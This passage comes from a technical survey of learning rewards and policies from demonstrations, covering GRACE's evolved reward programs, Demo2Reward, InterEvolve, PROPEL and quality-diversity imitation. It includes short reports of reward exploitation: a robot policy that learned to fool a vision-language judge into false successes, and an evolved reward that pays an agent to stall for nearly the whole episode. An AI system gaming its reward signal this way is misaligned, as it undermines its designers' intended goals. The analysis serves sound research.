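The data consist of four expert states, in which the agent faces the ball, and four states from a random policy. In three of the random states the agent is far from the ball, but in the fourth it has stopped beside the ball with its back turned. The program gives this fourth state a reward of 2, as if the agent had succeeded. If the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, the program's score is about −0.93.

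The mutation prompt contains the code, the fourth state and the reward of 2. The language model can see that distance alone isn't enough, and it replaces the test:

```python
def reward(state):
    facing = cell_ahead(state.agent) == state.red_ball
    return 2.0 if facing else -2.0
```

All eight states now get the right reward, and the score rises to about −0.31. The new program is 1.9 times as likely as its parent to be chosen next for mutation.

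*GRACE* includes a real example of a similar change, from experiments in the grid world BabyAI. An early program gave the full reward if the agent was within one step of its target, or if the target had disappeared, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version required the target to be directly in front of the agent and gave nothing when no target was visible. Another early program used the wrong number for the colour yellow. After ten generations, the language model had corrected this and added code to recognise boxes.

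### Results in BabyAI

In BabyAI tasks, an agent has to find objects, pick them up or open doors. A scripted bot supplied the demonstrations. *GRACE* reports that eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the evolved programs to separate expert states from random ones perfectly, including in trajectories the search hadn't used. With plenty of expert trajectories, a single random trajectory was enough for 95% accuracy.

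The researchers then trained new agents using the finished programs as rewards. Rewards from GAIL-like methods often fail this retraining test, described in the previous section. The table shows success rates after 10 million steps for some of the 20 tasks. GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task because with only eight, it almost never succeeded on most tasks.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories |
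|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks, one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE did better than GAIL on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four. It sometimes did better than the true reward too, because that reward arrives only on success, while an evolved program can also reward progress. When one program had to cover all the tasks, the language model wrote many new helper functions in the first ten generations and then mostly reused them.

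Some of GRACE's advantage over GAIL may come from its simpler input. GRACE's programs read a grid that lists the type and colour of every object. GAIL's discriminator, a small vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text), received images of the grid instead.

The researchers designed the three new tasks so that the language model couldn't have seen the solutions online. In PlaceBetween, the agent must put an object between two others, and in SortColors it must swap two balls between rooms. Agents trained on the true reward hardly ever completed either task, so these success rates are of little use for judging the evolved rewards. OpenMatchingDoor is more informative. The room contains one key and several doors, and the agent must open the door of the same colour as the key. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded in 79% of episodes, and those trained on GRACE's reward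 in only 35%, although GRACE's program had separated the recorded states perfectly.

### Results on robots and a phone

The second set of experiments used four simulated robots, whose states are lists of numbers. The researchers let the language model write a function that compares the expert's and learner's values for each number, including their averages and spread. The table shows average returns over five runs. GRACE used either GPT-4o or a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

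| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3 | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did better on every robot than GAIL given 10 trajectories. When GAIL was given 200, the only difference clearly larger than the variation between runs was on Humanoid, where GAIL did better. Humanoid has by far the longest list of numbers, and *GRACE* suggests that the language model has difficulty reasoning about so many numbers as text. Newer models may do this better, but the researchers still expect neural networks to be more suitable for rewards that depend on images or sound.

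The third set used recordings of people operating the Clock app on Android phones, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of pausing and running a stopwatch. The reward programs read a text description of the screen, and the researchers report that agents trained with these rewards learned all three tasks.

The negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings, so a program that only checked whether the Clock app was open would separate them from the demonstrations perfectly. An optional step makes the test harder by using expert screens where the task is unfinished as negative examples, but it relies on the language model to classify which screens show a finished task.

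### Has GRACE recovered the expert's reward?

The BabyAI and Android results show that GRACE can use very few demonstrations to find rewards that train good policies, but they are weaker evidence that it can infer what a demonstrator wants.

One reason is that the fitness only measures how well a program separates the recorded states. In the example with the red ball, a program that accepts a ball of any colour scores the same as the correct one unless some negative example shows the agent facing a ball of another colour. The same problem occurred with SortColors, where the search sometimes returned a program that checked whether the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but ignored where it dropped them. Random agents seldom do either, so the recorded data contain few states that this program gets wrong. *GRACE* notes that a suitable negative trajectory would easily fix such errors,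 but a trained policy can produce one only if it learns to exploit the error, and no policy learned SortColors.

In BabyAI, the researchers also counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. That state shows what the expert achieved but not how. In OpenTwoDoors, the agent must open the doors in a given order, but GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored that order. Preferences about the route, such as avoiding a particular room, would be just as hard to learn from the last state.

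The language model may also know or guess the goal without the demonstrations. The researchers gave it no source code or description of the environment, but the BabyAI programs in the paper search an instruction such as "the red ball" for an object and a colour. The timer program likewise reads the requested time from the user's instruction. In these cases the instruction states the goal, and GRACE has to work out how to tell from the screen or grid that the agent has achieved it.

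Any IRL method needs prior assumptions about which rewards are plausible, and a language model has learned many from human writing. These assumptions probably explain why eight trajectories were enough, but they also make the method most likely to fail when a demonstrator wants something unusual. GRACE's BabyAI experiments didn't test this case, because the demonstrator was a bot that carried out every instruction in the ordinary way, unlike Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver.

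### What an inspector can check

Reading a reward program can reveal some mistakes that success rates would hide. The SortColors error is one example, since the success rate was zero for every method. Another is in the later BabyAI program described above, which gives 100 for facing the target and otherwise $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target. An agent that stands beside the target without facing it therefore earns 0.5 per step. Episodes end on success or after 100 steps, and the agents' discount factor was 0.999. An agent beside the target earns 100 if it turns to face it immediately, but about 138 if it waits for 99 steps first. The best policy under this program therefore wastes almost the whole episode, but its success rate is still 100%. Rewarding only progress towards the target, as potential-based shaping does, would remove the incentive to wait.

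The timer program is longer, at just over 200 lines, and makes several assumptions a reader can question. It gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. If it can't find a time in the instruction, it assumes one minute. When it finds text like "5 minutes 0 seconds", it sets the hours to zero, so it would accept "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds" as a five-minute timer. An engineer could quickly test each case and correct the code.

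Comments in the code are less reliable. In the Hopper program printed in *GRACE*, the language model labelled two terms as bonuses for negative values of the first two numbers in the state. But each term adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward instead. With the program's other terms included, a value of −0.5 lowers the reward by 1.25 and a value of 0.5 lowers it by 1. Even so, policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward.

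The largest multiplier in the same program is on the sixth number in the state, labeled only "feature 5". In the standard Hopper environment this is the robot's forward speed, so the term makes sense, but a reader has to look that up. Even with clear names, a reader can't tell from the code whether the demonstrator cared about speed or merely tended to move faster than the learner. They also can't tell that a condition is missing unless they already have some idea of what the demonstrator wanted.

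### Evolving an instruction instead of a program

Code is a poor choice when the reward depends on what a camera sees. A vision-language model can judge from video whether a robot has completed a task, but its judgements are often wrong. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a robot policy on such judgements. Its reward rose steadily, but it never completed the task. The policy had learned to produce scenes that the model misclassified as successful.

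Their method, Demo2Reward, uses demonstrations to improve the written instruction that tells the model what success looks like. It needs between three and ten demonstrations, and a person marks the point at which each one succeeds. The program cuts every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at each successive step, so a few recordings provide many examples of unfinished attempts. It then repeats two steps 100 times:

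1. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, and writes a new instruction.
2. The first model judges all the clips with the new instruction. If it does better, the new instruction replaces the old one.

The search used by Gumbsch and colleagues keeps only one candidate at a time. The score is the share of unfinished clips judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of successful clips judged correctly. It mostly penalises false successes because a policy can learn to exploit them. On a task where a robot puts a can in a bin, the search cut false successes from 26.1% to zero, but the model also stopped recognising 31.2% of real successes. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model always answer "no" would have scored 1.000, so the search can easily get stuck on a useless reward. To guard against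 this, they run it repeatedly from different starting points.

The new instructions led to better policies in simulation and on a real robot that puts a lid on a pot. The real robot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. But the instructions don't always describe the task accurately. One referred to a blue stick as red because that matched how the model perceived the scene. Gumbsch and colleagues also state that they aren't recovering a reward from scratch, since the search starts from a written instruction. The human success labels add information about the goal that ordinary IRL doesn't have.

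### Separating structure from numbers

In GRACE, the language model writes the whole reward program, including constants such as Hopper's multipliers of 2, 3 and 0.5. A numerical method could choose these constants better. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with such a method for a humanoid robot that moves boxes. Its reward programs consist of stages, such as approaching a box and then pushing it, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on to the next. The language model revises the stages and the reward terms. For each version, CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its random noise, then tunes the constants.

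The system tests candidate programs with a fixed controller instead of training a policy for each one. The controller can respond to a new reward immediately, so testing a program takes only a batch of simulated attempts. The table shows success rates averaged over eight kinds of task.

| Reward program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% |
| Written by a person, constants tuned | 18.0% |
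| Language model's first attempt | 32.2% |
| Language model's first attempt, constants tuned | 34.6% |
| Evolved without tuning constants | 51.6% |
| Evolved with tuned constants | 86.5% |

Tuning the constants added only 2.4 percentage points to the language model's first attempt, but 34.9 points when the structure evolved as well. A good structure can look bad if its constants are wrong, so a search without tuning may discard it. Splitting the task into stages mattered even more, as the success rate fell to 44.7% when Xu and colleagues allowed only one stage.

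The full search took about two hours on one GPU for each kind of task. It measured fitness against a fixed list of success criteria, which a language model helped derive from the written request. Recordings of people handling objects were used only to train the controller beforehand. The same split could work in GRACE, whose score changes smoothly with the constants and requires no simulated attempts.

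Of the systems in this section, only three use demonstrations to choose the reward:

| System | What the search changes | What determines the score | Role of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Numbers in a human-written program | Whether a discriminator can tell the resulting behaviour from the expert's | Choose the numbers |
| *GRACE* | The whole program | Separation of expert states from others | Choose the program |
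| Gumbsch and colleagues | An instruction for a vision-language model | Agreement with human success labels | Choose the wording |
| Ma and colleagues | The whole program | True task score | None |
| Jaswal and colleagues | Reward and observation programs | Task success | None |
| *EvoNav* | The whole program | Correlation scores, then navigation metrics | None |
| Memery and Subr | Programs that detect physical events | How well detected events reflect similarities between simulations | None |
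| Xu and colleagues | Program structure and constants | Success criteria from a written request | Train the controller only |

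## Evolving and synthesising policies from demonstrations

A recovered reward, even a readable one, produces no behaviour until someone trains a policy on it. Other systems search for the policy directly, and they can use demonstrations in three ways. They can start the search from the demonstrations, which avoids the worst early candidates, and later practice on a known reward can make the policy better than the demonstrator. They can score candidates by how closely they match the demonstrations, which helps find policies that are hard to fit with gradients, such as short programs. They can also learn a reward from the demonstrations and use it to guide a search for behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Only this third use counts as IRL, while the other two are imitation, sometimes followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

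### PROPEL: alternating between a network and a program

A symbolic policy is a program, formula or decision tree that chooses actions. People can read it, but like reward code, it often has no useful gradient. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) address this problem in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* with PROPEL, a method that improves a neural network and then copies the improvement into a program.

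PROPEL's programs switch between PID controllers, which are standard feedback rules that steer a reading towards a target using the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change. In the racing simulator TORCS, PROPEL found a throttle program that uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Its target engine-speed reading is 0.45 when the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, and 0.39 otherwise.

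Each round has two steps:

1. **Update.** Hold the program $\pi$ fixed and add a neural network's output to it, giving the mixed policy $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$, where $\lambda$ limits the network's influence. Improve the network $f$ by reinforcement learning on the known cost of driving.
2. **Project.** Find the program that best imitates $h$. This step uses DAgger, with the program as the learner and $h$ as the expert.

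If $\Pi$ is the set of programs the language allows, the projection looks for

$$\pi_t \approx \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \|\pi - h_t\|^2.$$

Verma and colleagues proved a bound on how far the programs fall short of the best program $\pi^*$ in the language, averaged over $T$ rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(\pi_t)\Big] - J(\pi^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon}+\beta\Big).$$

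Here $J$ is the expected cost, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are the noise and bias in the estimated gradients, and $\epsilon$ is the projection error. More rounds shrink only the $1/T$ term, but the other errors don't accumulate. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, so averaging two policies' outputs never gives a higher cost than the average of their costs. Driving can easily violate this assumption. For example, one controller may pass an obstacle safely on the left and another on the right, while their average drives straight into it.

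The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A dash means more than half the runs crashed. The "copied once" program comes from an earlier method, NDPS, which trains a neural policy first and then imitates it.

| Track | Neural policy | Program, copied once | Program, PROPEL | Decision tree, PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
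| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

Copying the neural policy once reproduces its crash rate exactly. PROPEL does better partly because Verma and colleagues started it from a hand-written controller that was very slow, at 244 to 403 seconds a lap, but never crashed. When they started from trained neural policies instead, the resulting policies failed on several tracks.

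PROPEL does not infer a reward. The designer supplies the cost function, and the demonstrations come from the method's own mixed policy, which can label any number of new states. An inferred reward could replace the supplied cost function in the update step, but Verma and colleagues didn't try this.

### Do programs transfer better, or just drive more slowly?

Verma and colleagues also tested each policy on the four tracks it hadn't trained on. PROPEL's programs usually finished in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, and the neural policies in two. But in eight of the 20, the neural policy had mostly failed to learn its own training track. In the other 12, the programs usually finished in five and the neural policies in two.

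Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with sharper turns because they drove more slowly. They retrained neural policies with half the usual weight on speed along the track. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track. About three quarters of those 13 also completed one new track, and 69% completed another. On a harder training track, only four of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four also completed both new tracks. With the original reward, every network in the earlier experiments had crashed on the new tracks.

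The programs' advantage in these races may therefore have little to do with their being programs. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that PROPEL would also stop transferring if it optimised its performance on the training tracks better. They expect programs to have an advantage when a task needs organised memory. In an open maze, an evolutionary search with a language model found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works in a maze of any size. A recurrent neural network rarely solved even the small training mazes. The comparison is uneven, because breadth-first search relies on the agent being able to jump between distant cells.

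### Breeding formulas

Genetic programming can search for a symbolic policy without a neural policy alongside it. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) wanted control formulas that engineers running wind or gas turbines could understand. Each candidate policy is a tree with operations at its internal nodes and constants or state variables at its leaves. Crossover swaps subtrees between two parents, and mutation typically changes a constant by about 10%.

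Each part of a formula adds to its complexity. A constant, variable, addition or multiplication adds 1, a division adds 2, and an "if" adds 5, so $0.5x + y$ scores 5. The search returns the best formula at each level of complexity, so an engineer can decide how much performance to give up for a simpler one.

Hein and colleagues compared this search under two kinds of fitness. Imitation fitness measured how closely a formula's actions matched those of a well-performing neural policy. Return fitness measured the return each formula achieved in a neural network model of the system, trained on records of ordinary operation. Return fitness produced better policies on their benchmarks, which were mountain car, cart-pole balancing and a simulated industrial control task.

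This is likely because imitation fitness counts every recorded state equally. A search that prefers short formulas is especially likely to settle on a policy like "always stay", which matches nearly all of the two-room expert's actions but never reaches B. Neither version infers a reward, since return fitness uses the rewards in the operating records.

A short formula isn't always easy to read either. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) imitated a neural policy that swings up a pendulum and balances it. After four rounds, the search had a working formula that multiplies one input, $x_1$, by $\cos(\exp(\text{sign}(\dots)))$. The sign is almost always +1 or −1, so the cosine is either about −0.91 or about 0.93, and the formula in effect switches between pushing with $x_1$ and pushing against it. By round 56, the search had found a 121-token formula that resembled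 the neural policy more closely but performed only slightly better.

### Policy code revised by a language model

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, divide the work between a language model and a single demonstration. From a description of the task, the language model writes the policy as code with named intermediate quantities, such as the car's distance from the centre of the track. It leaves the numbers adjustable, and gradient descent chooses the values that make the demonstrated actions most probable. The method then repeats four steps:

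1. The language model writes tests of how the policy ought to behave.
2. The fitted policy runs, and the program records every intermediate quantity at every step.
3. A Python interpreter runs the tests on these records, and the language model receives the results.
4. The language model revises the code, and gradient descent fits the numbers again.

One test checked whether a simulated racing car steered back towards the centre after leaving the track. The car was off the track for 74 of 1,000 steps and steered towards the centre on only 14.9% of those steps. The language model then added a term that strengthens the correction when the car is off the track.

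The table gives average scores over ten runs in this task, where a person with a joystick supplied the demonstration. A reset is a fresh start of the environment.

| Method | Language model calls | Resets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 871 |
| Small neural network, imitation | 0 | 0 | 637 |
| First version of the code, imitation | 1 | 0 | 767 |
| Revised code, imitation | 9 | 4 | 882 |
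| Revised code, then reinforcement learning | 9 | 404 | 901 |
| Evolved policy programs, no demonstration | 2,016 | 8,064 | 847 |

The last row is for MLES, in which a language model proposes whole programs and evolution selects among them. With only 16 calls, MLES scored 240. Fitting the numbers to a demonstration can thus replace a lot of search. Zhu and colleagues' own method revises one candidate at a time, so it has no population. It does not infer a reward, and the final reinforcement learning uses the task's true score.

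The language model's assumptions can also override the demonstration. It assumed the car would aim for a lower speed when its wheels slipped, but the fitted weight on slipping was positive, which raised the target speed. The language model changed its measure of slipping twice, and the weight was positive both times. It then allowed only weights of zero or below, and the fitted value was −0.004. The measures may have been poor, or the driver may not have slowed down. Either way, the final code contains a rule for slippery conditions that came from the language model's assumptions about driving.

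### Quality-diversity search

All these methods aim for one good policy, whereas quality-diversity search collects many policies that do a task well in different ways. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, give the example of a robot that could respond to a damaged leg by switching to a stored policy that hops on the other.

The designer first chooses a few measures of behaviour. For a two-legged robot, these might be the share of time each foot touches the ground. A grid divides the possible values into cells, and an archive stores at most one policy per cell. In the basic algorithm, MAP-Elites, the search varies a stored policy, runs the result and finds its cell. The new policy goes into the archive if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the policy already there. A mediocre hopping policy stays in the archive alongside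 an excellent running one because they fall in different cells.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, give the usual measure of success, which adds up the best fitness in each occupied cell:

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{c}\ \max\{F(\pi) : \pi \text{ falls in cell } c\}.$$

Grids become impractical with many measures. With 50 divisions per measure, two measures give 2,500 cells, but seven give about 780 billion.

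### Filling an archive from four demonstrations

Using a learned reward as the fitness creates a problem. With a discriminator like GAIL's, a gait that nobody demonstrated scores badly even if it works well. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, made three changes to the reward:

- The discriminator compares compressed descriptions of the expert's and learner's steps, and estimates the Wasserstein distance between them. This makes training more stable.
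- The discriminator also receives the behaviour measures for the current step, such as which feet are on the ground, so it can judge different gaits differently.
- The agent earns a bonus of $1/(1+p)$ per step, where $p$ is the share of all past steps with the same measures. If the robot has had both feet in the air on 10% of steps, doing so again earns 0.91. A combination seen on 70% of steps earns 0.59.

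The search keeps one main policy. Reinforcement learning estimates which changes to the policy's parameters would raise the learned reward and which would alter each behaviour measure. The search combines these changes using random weights to make new policies, then tries to add them to the archive. An evolution strategy then shifts the weights towards the combinations that improved the archive most. After each round, the search trains the reward model on the demonstrations and the main policy's latest behaviour.

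Yu and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with four demonstrations each. They took the demonstrations from an archive trained on the true reward, choosing four good policies that behaved as differently as possible. The table compares the new archives with archives trained on the true reward, and all scores use the true reward.

| Robot | Training reward | QD score (millions) | Cells filled | Average policy | Best policy |
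|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Learned | 3.80 | 98% | 1,547 | 4,553 |
| HalfCheetah | True | 6.75 | 94% | 2,871 | 8,942 |
| Walker2d | Learned | 3.07 | 87% | 1,407 | 4,142 |
| Walker2d | True | 3.64 | 77% | 1,891 | 5,588 |
| Humanoid | Learned | 6.40 | 75% | 3,447 | 6,875 |
| Humanoid | True | 5.71 | 50% | 4,570 | 9,691 |

On Humanoid, the learned reward gave a QD score 12% higher than the true reward did. It filled 50% more cells, but its policies were worse on average. The best policy in the new archive typically scored below all four demonstrations, which ranged from 7,806 to 9,723, so copying a demonstration would have been a better way to get a single good walking policy. Walker2d was the only task on which the best policy beat the best demonstration, scoring 4,142 against 3,722.

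The method also clearly beat other learned rewards on Humanoid, with a QD score of 6.40 million compared with 2.31 million for the same search using AIRL's reward. On HalfCheetah, its lead over most of the alternatives was within the variation between the three runs, and one older method scored slightly higher. The exploration bonus mattered most on Humanoid, where removing it cut the QD score to 3.54 million.

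The true reward also helped select policies, which weakens the case that four demonstrations are enough. Yu and colleagues' pseudocode scores new policies with the learned reward. But Wan and colleagues, largely the same team, state in a follow-up that they added policies to the archive according to the true reward, as the earlier work had done, so that errors in the learned reward wouldn't build up. The true reward therefore determined which policy kept each cell and, because the evolution strategy follows improvements in the archive, influenced where the search went next. Someone with only demonstrations couldn't select policies this way, and their archive might fill with policies that score well only with the discriminator.

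Wan and colleagues replaced the per-step bonus with a bonus for whole episodes that land in an empty cell. Adding it raised GAIL's QD score by up to 185%, and the best result on Humanoid was 20% above that of the archive trained on the true reward. These scores depend on the true reward in the same way.

Both methods infer a reward, so they count as IRL. But Yu and colleagues evaluated the archive and didn't train new policies on the finished reward, so it is unclear whether that reward would be useful by itself. The designers added the bonus for variety, and the demonstrators may have had no interest in unusual gaits.

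### Readable policies and readable rewards

With a readable policy, a person can see what an agent will do in states missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the two-room world gains a third room, C, where "move" leads to B. The program "if in A, move; otherwise stay" stays in C, while "if in B, stay; otherwise move" goes to B. Both programs fit the expert's recordings perfectly, so the demonstrations don't show which is right. Software can sometimes check a short policy across all states. Verma and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to verify in half a second that one of PROPEL's programs responds smoothly to its inputs.

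To predict what an agent will do from its reward, a reader has to work out the best plan under that reward. This can be hard even when the code is short, as with the BabyAI program that accidentally rewarded waiting. But a reward of 1 for being in room B and 0 elsewhere gives an agent in room C a reason to leave, without a separate rule for room C.

The policy program doesn't reveal whether the behaviour had a purpose. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that predicting people often doesn't require one, because much everyday behaviour follows a routine such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes Python programs that might explain what it has observed. Bayes' rule then weights each program $\lambda$:

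$$P(\lambda \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\lambda)\prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda).$$

Each program predicts one action for the current observation $o_t$. That action gets probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share the remaining $\varepsilon$. This is Bayesian IRL, except that it infers programs instead of rewards.

ROTE predicted people's next moves in a grid game about as accurately as other people did. Given 20 steps of scripted agents' behaviour in one grid, it also predicted their next ten actions in a different one. It was less accurate there than in the original grid but still beat behaviour cloning, direct prediction by a language model, and a method that infers goals and beliefs. Jha and colleagues didn't compare it with an IRL method that learns a reward. People were much better than ROTE at predicting the moves of some players, including those with a goal such as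 moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

Whether a policy program or a reward program transfers better to a new environment depends on what changes. If only the layout changes, a policy that relies on relative readings, such as distance from the centre line, can work immediately, as some of PROPEL's programs did on new tracks. An agent with a readable reward may need to plan or train again first. If the controls change, the policy usually fails, as the clone did when "stay" and "move" swapped effects, but an agent with the correct reward can retrain.

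When the costs change, as with the penalty for using the door, a reward helps only if its size is also right. The policy program goes through the door whatever the penalty, and a reader cannot tell from its code that the choice should depend on how much B is worth.
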